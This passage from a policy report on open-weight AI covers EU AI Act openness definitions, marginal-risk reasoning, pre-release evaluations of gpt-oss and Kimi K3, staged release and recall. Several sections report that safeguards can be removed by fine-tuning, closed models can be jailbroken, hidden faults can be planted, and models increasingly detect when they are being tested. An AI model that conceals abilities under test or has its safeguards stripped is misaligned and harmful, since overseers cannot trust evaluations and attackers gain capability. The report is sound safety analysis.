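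These critics also complain of "open-washing", in which a company claims openness without providing it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, accuses Meta of this. The OSI's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* objects that the licence discriminates against some users and forbids some fields of use. Willison, who stresses that he is not a lawyer, finds it credible that Meta calls Llama open source partly because of the AI Act's exemption. If that was Meta's plan, the 2025 guidelines defeated it, because the Commission examines the terms of the licence and ignores the advertising. But a company that attaches a permissive licence to its weights still qualifies under the guidelines, even if it says little about how it made them.

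The Open Source Initiative (OSI) tried to settle what openness requires with its own definition, which has no force in EU law. The definition requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. To meet it, developers must share the data they can legally share and say where to find data that is public or for sale. For data they may not share, such as medical records, a detailed description is enough.

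The Commission asks for less than the Open Source Initiative (OSI). It requires neither the training code nor a description detailed enough to repeat the work, and it tolerates some bans on dangerous uses, whereas the OSI insists that people may use a system for any purpose. Mistral released the weights of Mixtral, an earlier model, under Apache 2.0, which satisfies the Commission's licence test, but the model failed when volunteers checked it against the OSI's definition. According to the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, BLOOM would probably meet that definition if its developers changed its licence, which restricts use. The Commission might accept the existing licence if it judged the restrictions to be proportionate safety terms.

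Some critics find even the OSI's definition too lenient. Zaitsev, quoted in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, says a model is not open source unless its training data is freely available to everyone. The OSI replies that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a "tiny" niche of models trained only on open data. It would exclude most medical AI, for example, because hospitals cannot publish their patients' records. Laws on copyright and the public domain also differ between countries, so a developer may be confident that it can legally use a text but not that it can legally share it.

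European copyright law also makes it harder for developers to publish their training data. Open Future's interview study, *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*, found that rules on sharing data differ across the EU, so research groups each collect their own copy of the web. It recommends giving scientific institutions a legal right to host and share data for research. Until the EU does something like this, requiring developers to publish all their data would penalise some of them for obeying copyright law.

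Few models would pass a strict test. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the release of training data and code uncommon. Only five models or model families passed the OSI's trial: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. Apertus shows that developers can publish nearly everything about a larger model, but its makers had support from public institutions and the use of a national supercomputer.

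However, a developer that failed a strict test could still publish its model. It would only have to do the same paperwork as closed developers. A company that can afford a large training run can usually manage this, but a small group outside the EU might struggle to find and pay a representative there.

The present test also exempts providers from writing technical documentation without making them publish an adequate substitute. The documentation describes how the developer trained and tested a model, and what the tests showed. Someone who downloads the weights can run new tests but cannot reconstruct the developer's. The Commission could close much of this gap by requiring exempt providers to publish their training code, their test results and a good description of their data, but not the data itself. That would be close to the OSI's definition, and providers would not have to break copyright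 or privacy law to comply.

For now, outsiders depend on the public summary to learn about the training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports on research that assessed companies' summaries and found that open-source developers did better than others. This suggests that many open-source developers could manage a somewhat stricter rule, though those who already publish a lot may not be typical.

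### Would a stricter definition produce more openness?

Governments differ in whether and how they define open-source models. Under a framework proposed in Singapore, open-source developers are expected to provide all the code and data needed to retrain a model, while a US bill on model transparency mentions open-source models without defining them. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out how companies would respond as a regulator changes the definition.

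The game has two players: a developer with a general-purpose model, and a specialist company that may fine-tune it for a particular market. The regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open-source, on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (everything published, no restrictions), and sets a penalty for models that fall short. Under the AI Act, the penalty corresponds to the cost of complying with the duties that open-source providers are exempt from. The players then agree how to split the revenue, the developer chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. Revenue rises in step with the model's final performance.

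The developer's profit is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p,

where it pays the penalty p only if the model's openness, ω, is below the regulator's threshold, θ. Performance is α₀ before fine-tuning and α₁ afterwards. The first term is income. A closed model earns the developer its agreed share of the revenue, δ, while an open one earns it only a benefit to its reputation, ε. The next two terms are the cost of documenting and releasing the model, which rises with openness, and the cost of hosting it, c, which falls because users of an open model run it themselves. Openness also makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist, who therefore improves the model more.

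A developer that would otherwise stay closed opens its model just enough to meet the threshold if the penalty is higher than

θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

This amount is proportional to θ, so a regulator that demands twice as much openness needs roughly twice the penalty to get it. The amount also rises with the model's performance, because the developer of a strong model gives up more subscription income by opening it.

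Regulation can help both companies when the model is weak. In one example, the model's initial performance is 0.1, and without regulation the developer keeps it almost fully closed. The specialist barely improves it, to 0.102, and the two companies earn 0.047 and 0.049. With a suitable threshold and penalty, the developer opens the model, the specialist improves it much more, and both companies earn more. Without regulation, the developer's share of the revenue would be too small to cover the cost of opening the model, but the penalty changes the bargain in the developer's favour.

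When initial performance is 1, regulation can only move money between the developer and the specialist. Without regulation, each earns about 0.49. A higher threshold can make the developer open the model, which raises the specialist's profit and the final performance but lowers the developer's profit. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. If the threshold and the penalty are both extreme, the developer withdraws the model from the market.

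The AI Act's exemption is therefore unlikely to persuade a leading company to publish its weights, because the company would save little on documentation compared with the subscription revenue it would lose. Above 10²⁵ FLOP even that small incentive disappears, since the provider has the same duties whether the model is open or closed. The definition of open source matters more to companies that already publish weights and are deciding whether to drop a restrictive clause or describe their data. These companies might accept a modest extra requirement to keep the exemption, but would give it up if the law demanded complete openness.

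These conclusions depend on the formulas Qiu and colleagues chose, although the formulas fit one observed pattern, that developers tend to keep their better models more closed. The game leaves out competition between developers, who might open their models to win customers from a rival. It also puts openness on a single scale, so it cannot distinguish a company that publishes its data but restricts use from one that does the opposite. Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness and better performance are generally good, but they acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider the safety risks.

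## Whether powerful models should be released openly

The AI Act gives open-source developers lighter duties and leaves them free to publish their weights. Whether governments should stop developers from publishing the most capable models is a separate question. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The argument for restriction has five premises:

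- Nobody can recall the weights after release.
- People who hold the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
- Nobody can monitor what people do with all the copies.
- The model gives attackers materially more than they already have.
- The added harm outweighs the benefits of open release.

The premises about recall, safeguards and monitoring apply to almost any open model, including harmless ones. The case against a particular release therefore depends mainly on how much the model would help attackers and what everyone else would lose without it.

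### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in this way, because that is an open-weight model, which now has more than three million downloads a month. Repositories can remove a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but determined people can find a copy elsewhere.

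A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but an open release is irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. It favours caution when better evidence about a model is on its way, since waiting a few months deprives the public of only a few months of benefits. Some of the danger from a release can fade as companies repair the software that the model could once attack, though knowledge of how to make a pathogen stays useful for much longer.

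There is strong evidence that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI's researchers made before the model's release, which refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it for an ordinary purpose.

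Closed models have weaknesses too. People jailbreak them, and customers who fine-tune them through a company's service can sometimes override their safety training. But the company keeps control of the model and can respond, whereas the publisher of an open model cannot.

Nobody can monitor how people use a model on their own machines. But the largest open models take so much equipment and expertise to run that Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced groups to misuse them this way. Other users have to rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor for abuse if it chooses to.

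The lack of monitoring also makes the record of harm hard to interpret. Özcan and colleagues accept that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not occurred when they wrote, but warn against treating this as evidence of safety. It is some evidence that the models of that time posed little catastrophic risk, since people would notice a catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence about fraud or harassment, which researchers could easily fail to trace to a particular model, and it is no evidence about more capable models.

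### Marginal risk

Attackers already have search engines, textbooks, hacking tools and other AI models. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what would exist without it:

marginal risk = R(B + M) − R(B)

Here M is the new model, B is the baseline of everything that attackers and defenders would have without it, and R is the resulting risk to society, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Marginal risk can be negative, because a model may help defenders more than attackers.

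Bengio and colleagues warn that model releases can together add a great deal of risk even if each adds an acceptable amount. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a certain kind of serious cyberattack has a 1.0% chance of happening in any year. Five developers then release models one after another, and each model raises that chance by 0.4 percentage points. A regulator that allows any release adding no more than 0.5 points would approve all five, and the yearly chance would rise to 3.0%.

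The regulator's verdict on the fifth model depends on the baseline:

| Baseline for the fifth model (invented numbers) | Yearly chance without it | Yearly chance with it | Added risk | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world before all five releases | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 points | No |
| The four earlier open models | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.4 points | Yes |
| The four, plus a closed model that attackers can jailbreak | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 points | Yes |
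| The four, plus an equally capable open model due from a rival in three months | 2.9% on average | 3.0% | 0.1 points | Yes |

If the fifth model is compared with the world before all five releases, its developer takes the blame for the other four as well, even though blocking the fifth would lower the chance by only 0.4 percentage points. But no other comparison shows how much the chance has grown in total.

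The comparison with a closed model is fair only while attackers can jailbreak that model. If its owner fixes the weakness a month later, the chance without the fifth model falls back to 2.6%, which means the open release has added 0.4 points and nobody can withdraw it. The comparison with a rival's future model is flawed because every developer can use the same excuse. If each one publishes because the others soon will, nobody counts the risk they create together.

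Marginal risk is therefore the right measure of what blocking one release would achieve, but a government also needs to limit the total risk from all releases. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed what they can safely release. A developer can do this for its own models, but somebody else has to add up the risk from every developer's models.

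Estimates of marginal risk also depend on the attacker. A model that teaches a novice to handle a virus may add nothing to a state laboratory's abilities. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) found that evaluators often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated, which makes results hard to compare. It proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing.

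### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, a model released in August 2025, is one of the most detailed published attempts to measure marginal risk before a release. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the "High" level of danger in the company's safety rules, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model reaches "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

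Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared these with three open-weight rivals (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High" capability in both fields.

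On four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point in a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three. It outscored human experts on a test with long written answers but remained well short of them at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The comparison with the open rivals was closer:

- It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge.
- It was slightly better than DeepSeek's model on laboratory protocols.
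- It was statistically indistinguishable from all three rivals on the written answers.
- It was clearly better than all three at troubleshooting experiments.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. gpt-oss scored below o3 in hacking.

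Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological capability of open models, without substantially advancing the frontier. OpenAI's safety advisory group agreed that the model did not reach "High", and the company released it.

The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, which is an important gap in the design. They therefore underestimated what an attacker could already get from the rivals and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. When they compared the ordinary gpt-oss, without browsing, with the ordinary rivals, at least one rival scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests. The tests measured answers to questions, not whether real people could do more harm with the model's help.

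The baseline has also risen since then. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and o3, the closed model OpenAI used for comparison, about 147. By April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had reached about 152. A developer that now asks whether its release would advance open models will therefore compare it with open models that are stronger than o3, at least in general ability. A new model can be far more capable than gpt-oss was and still not count as an advance.

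### How far open models trail closed ones

According to the most recent estimate, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368 points.

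The gap between open and closed models is not necessarily shrinking steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, while Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. Both methods exclude models that companies have not released, so open models are probably further behind the most advanced private systems.

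Open models trail further in hacking, where the danger is easier to test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of this gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer exercises that required attacking a simulated network. The open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, matched closed models four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older in the longer exercises. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

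Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In one simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so in 20 cases on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

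The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. K3's success therefore shows that it can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has a way in, but not that it could defeat a well-protected company. According to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, open models are currently about six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, and the newer GLM-5.3 is the strongest open model.

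A short gap between closed and open models lowers the marginal risk of an open release if attackers can already get the same help from a closed model. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which attackers using the public versions have to get past, so many attackers first get easy access to these abilities when an open model is released. AISI therefore treats the gap as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses using the best closed models, and a shorter gap leaves them less time to do this.

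The AI Act's heaviest duties may also not apply to the leading open models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It scores about the same on Epoch's index as Grok 4, which Epoch estimates, more speculatively, took roughly 86 times as much compute. The provider of a model below the threshold need not test it for systemic risk unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

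### What open release is good for

Independent research is the benefit of open release most clearly linked to safety. To study how a model works internally, researchers need its weights, which a company's programming interface does not provide. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek's release of R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier. AISI warns about the risks of open release but relies on open weights for some of its research.

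Privacy matters most to organisations such as hospitals, which can run an open model on their own computers without sending patients' data to anyone. They can also rely on a downloaded model staying the same, whereas a company can change or retire a closed model that its customers have built their work around.

Open models are often much cheaper than closed ones. AISI used developers' advertised prices to compare pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, calculated in September 2026 that the best open model was three points behind the leading closed one on a common index, at 60% of the price. Several companies can sell access to the same open model, and this competition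 helps keep prices low for all users, including attackers.

The wider economic gains are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight AI, so they turned to research on related fields, including an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. AI models may not follow the same pattern, because they cost far more to run than most software.

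Governments also value independence from foreign suppliers. If a European ministry runs an open model on its own machines, no foreign company or government can cut off its access. This independence is incomplete, because the strongest open model comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company, and the ministry would rely on Moonshot to publish the next version. Someone involved in making or modifying a model could also plant a hidden fault in it. Casper and colleagues associate this danger with the long chains of developers behind many open models.

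Some of these benefits do not require powerful models. Mozilla's examples include speech models for te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's Māori people, and a program that diagnoses diseased cassava plants on a farmer's phone without an internet connection. A restriction on only the most capable models would not affect either example, but it would affect safety research on advanced models, and companies and governments that want a strong model of their own.

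Open release could also affect defenders against cyberattacks. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can protect against millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because a well-staffed technology company gains more from an open model than a hospital with old software. The same release may therefore make the company safer and the hospital less safe.

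### Whether restriction concentrates power

Opponents of restriction also argue that it would concentrate power. If the most capable models stay closed, a few companies decide who may use them, at what price and for which purposes, and the companies' home governments can influence these decisions. This control matters more as AI becomes more important to the economy and defence. Tse and colleagues count wider distribution of power among the main benefits of open weights, which allow more countries and organisations to develop, test and govern AI.

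Defenders of restriction can reply that weights are only one source of power. Someone who downloads a very large model still needs the computers to run it, and those with the most computers can do the most with it. Only a few organisations can afford to train such models, and they can stop publishing them whenever they like. Open release also spreads power to criminals and hostile states as well as to small companies and poorer countries.

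This reply is stronger for individuals than for companies and governments. Few people can run a model with trillions of parameters at home, but many companies can rent or buy enough machines, and each becomes an alternative to the original developer. Restricting open release would remove those alternatives, though a government could reduce the damage by requiring developers to give researchers, auditors and smaller companies access on fair terms. Someone would still decide who qualifies for access, so the power would face more checks but would not be widely shared.

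### Release in stages

Many researchers reject a simple choice between open and closed release. Özcan and colleagues propose that a model should become more open only as its developer shows that this is safe. They want public bodies such as AISI to set risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. The developer would assess the model against these standards before any release. Özcan and colleagues cite AISI's work on safety cases as an example of how to do this.

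Under this plan, most models would remain open. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would give the weights only to researchers whose identity and credentials it had checked. Medical databases such as UK Biobank vet researchers in a similar way. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could not copy the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

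Some people want common standards because each company now decides for itself whether to release a model openly. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Within days, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on some general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, but nobody had required DeepSeek to check for it.

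The plan's weakness is that safety is very hard to demonstrate. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A regulator that demanded proof of safety would have to block every powerful model. In practice, the regulator would have to decide how much testing is enough, a question Özcan and colleagues leave to future standards.

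Tse and colleagues give more detail in their framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI published in November 2026. They divide models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone alters the model to do harm. The developer may publish the weights, with documentation and ordinary safety practices.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further protection. The developer may release the model in stages, limit it to vetted users or keep it on its own servers while it considers publishing the weights.
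- **Red:** the model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, for example in biology or hacking. The developer suspends the release.

The developer places a model in a zone by considering who might misuse it, where people will use it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. It must judge the model by the most dangerous version a capable attacker could make, rather than the version it plans to publish. This requires tests on deliberately altered copies and audits by people with full access to the weights. The developer must also compare the model with existing tools and repeat the relevant tests after any major change. An open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer loses control of it after publication.

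Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security organisations examined the model first, then the company offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging lets the developer change its plans if testers find something alarming, and it gives defenders time to prepare. This protection ends once the weights are published, so the value of the earlier stages depends on whether the developer would really cancel the release.

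The framework is voluntary, and one of the organisations behind it publishes open models and has a commercial interest in continuing to do so. It relies on an overall judgement without numerical limits, so two developers could place the same model in different zones. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. As the frontier advances, a model could qualify for lighter checks even though it is more capable than one that needed a full audit a year earlier. The red lines limit this danger only if the lighter checks can detect a model that crosses them.

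### Problems that remain unsolved

Developers could decide much more easily whether to release a model openly if nobody could make it dangerous afterwards. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems that prevent this. They believe that anyone can undo any safeguard with enough additional training, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it require a lot of training.

The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because a model cannot output information it never learned. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that this resists harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Filtering has worked well for broad areas of biology and less well for narrow topics. When OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biological sources for gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biological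 ability. A user can also give a filtered model the missing information, for example by connecting it to a collection of documents.

Some researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models. Tse and colleagues report that current methods tend to hide the knowledge instead, and that other researchers have recovered it with little effort. Evaluations can make such defences look more durable than they are. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

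Researchers have designed hidden marks to trace altered copies of a released model back to the original and to identify text or images that a model produced. A skilled user can remove these marks, but they may still help investigators catch careless offenders.

Hacking is an especially difficult case for data filtering, because removing the knowledge attackers need would also make a model less useful to the people who repair software. If a model is good at hacking, delaying its release may protect the public better than any change to the model, provided software companies use the time to fix the flaws it finds.

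## Enforcing limits on models that anyone can copy

A developer can delay a release only while nobody else has the weights. In July 2026 the US government had to consider what to do about Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone could already download and which came close to the performance of the best American models. The model's debut rattled Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

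### The dispute over Kimi K3

Officials discussed adding Chinese AI companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The department had considered this in 2025, and according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), it would in effect have barred US companies from using the models without permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described another idea, making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

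Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that China might impose limits of its own by restricting exports of its AI technology, including open-weight models. Such export restrictions could do more than any of the American measures to keep the next Kimi off American computers, because they would take effect before the weights were published.

The case for sanctions rested on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of training K3 this way on Anthropic's models, and Bessent called this theft. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, doubts the claim because Anthropic's Fable 5 had been available only briefly before K3 appeared. The timing makes it less likely that Moonshot used Fable 5, but it may have used earlier models. Masnick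 also thinks "theft" is the wrong word for distillation, especially when American companies trained their own models on other people's writing.

On 24 July the chipmaker Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". They argued that open weights increase competition and give customers control over their own data, and that closed models are not inherently safe, since people can breach or misuse them too. According to the text on Microsoft's website, they wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying of closed models and no sweeping limits on distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first 25 companies sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google signed within days, and Willison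 (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He proposed keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. His reason for testing was that a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defence against it would take years.

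His critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release models. Masnick points out that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. But the letter's signatories also have interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and cloud companies can charge for hosting a model they did not pay to train.

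Mandatory testing could amount to a ban on open models, depending on what counts as a pass. If the government tests closed models with their safeguards on, but open models with their safeguards removed because users can remove them, two models with identical abilities can get different results. The difference is justified, but every open model above some level of ability would fail. Amodei's proposal would then ban the most capable open models, though not open models in general. An article in Tech Policy Press defends a similar position, calling a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but concluding that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

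Others think Anthropic wants too little regulation. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

### Whom a restriction can reach

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Both depend on whom the ban applies to.

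No government can eliminate every copy of a popular model. An office connection of one gigabit per second can transfer K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights in about three and a half hours. But running the model takes at least 20 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to load the weights, so most people who use K3 rent access from a company that has the machines. Requiring those companies to stop offering it could greatly reduce its use, even though the copies would remain.

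Reducing use does not always reduce harm. Such a rule would stop a casual fraudster who looks for the easiest tool, but might only inconvenience a criminal group that can rent computers abroad.

Only the original publisher can prevent copies from existing, and rules that apply before the upload work well against a company within the government's reach. Once the weights are public, the government can still make the publisher take down the official download page and hold back the next version. But these restrictions also deprive users of whatever good the model would have done, and users may choose a foreign model instead. A contributor to Just Security expects that if Washington shuts down American open-weight development, most governments, universities and start-ups will adopt Chinese models, since they cannot afford to build their own frontier models.

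Most people find models through a few download sites. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn't building* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CEPS, recommends giving GitHub and Hugging Face legal duties, which it calls the one option Europe has not yet used. A law could require the sites to remove a model after an official order, or to refuse very large models whose developers have not filed the required documents. Sites can find exact copies automatically, because identical files produce the same digital fingerprint. A slight change to the weights produces a new fingerprint, so the sites would also have to look for altered copies under other names. They might remove harmless models to be safe, and determined users would turn to mirror sites and file-sharing networks.

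Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, while the model's weights stayed available on Hugging Face. CEPS treats the episode as evidence of how hard it is to enforce rules abroad. But Italy acted against the app and not the download sites, so the case is weak evidence of how well an order to those sites would have worked.

Companies that sell access to a model on their own servers are probably the most useful point of control for the largest models. They can verify customers, watch for abuse and refuse dangerous requests. They can also add filters to an open model with weak built-in safeguards, which its publisher cannot do for copies it does not run. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise points policymakers towards firms that provide access to models rather than towards export controls. Monitoring costs money, however, and customers lose some privacy. A company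 that only rents out computers has less control because it cannot easily tell which model a customer has loaded without inspecting the customer's data, but it could verify the customer's identity and keep records for the police.

Governments can also forbid businesses to use a model. Most established companies would obey, since they have auditors, insurers and a reputation to protect, so legitimate use would fall sharply but misuse would not. Amodei rejects a US ban on using Chinese models for this reason, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes him. He adds that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. A ban of this kind makes more sense if the worry is that a model contains a hidden fault, or that businesses will depend on a foreign supplier. It does little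 to stop data reaching Beijing, because that danger comes from the developer's own online service, and a company that runs its own copy sends nothing to the developer.

Limits are hardest to enforce against individuals. A law could make it an offence to possess or run a certain model, but finding offenders would mean searching private computers. Prosecutors would mostly add the charge against people already caught for another crime. The law would also make criminals of hobbyists and safety researchers who had done no harm. Punishing fraud or hacking instead avoids this problem, but it applies only after someone has committed or attempted the crime.

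### Recalling a published model

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uploads the weights to Hugging Face under the MIT licence without telling the European Commission. A month later, researchers find that the model can break into hospital networks. By then, a company in Frankfurt is selling access to it, a firm in Lyon has built it into a product, and there are copies on servers in Virginia and Singapore.

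The developer has already broken the AI Act several times. The open-source exemption does not apply to a model of this size, so the developer should have notified the Commission, appointed a representative in the EU, and tested the model.

The AI Office can investigate this model more easily than a closed one because it can download the weights and test them without asking the developer. According to CEPS, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking abilities. The AI Office still needs the staff and equipment to run such tests itself, and CEPS considers acquiring them a priority.

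If the tests confirm the danger, the Commission can use Article 93 of the Act to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may talk to the provider first, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers. It can also fine a provider that ignores a request.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same meanings apply to models, the developer in Hangzhou can carry out a withdrawal in part but has almost no means of carrying out a recall:

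| Copy | What the Commission can demand of the developer | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own online service | Close it to EU customers or add safeguards | Customers elsewhere |
| The official Hugging Face page | Take the files down | Copies that others have uploaded |
| The host in Frankfurt | Warn the host and ask it to stop | The host's service, if it refuses |
| The product from Lyon | Warn the firm and explain the danger | The product, unless another authority acts |
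| Servers in Virginia and Singapore | Publish a warning | The copies and their use |

The MIT licence lets people keep using and sharing the copies they have, so the developer has no contractual right to demand that the Frankfurt host stop. If the developer had used terms like those of Kimi K3, which require larger companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, it could refuse to sign new agreements and perhaps end existing ones. Such a clause can therefore make a later withdrawal of the model more effective, although it disqualifies the developer from the open-source exemption.

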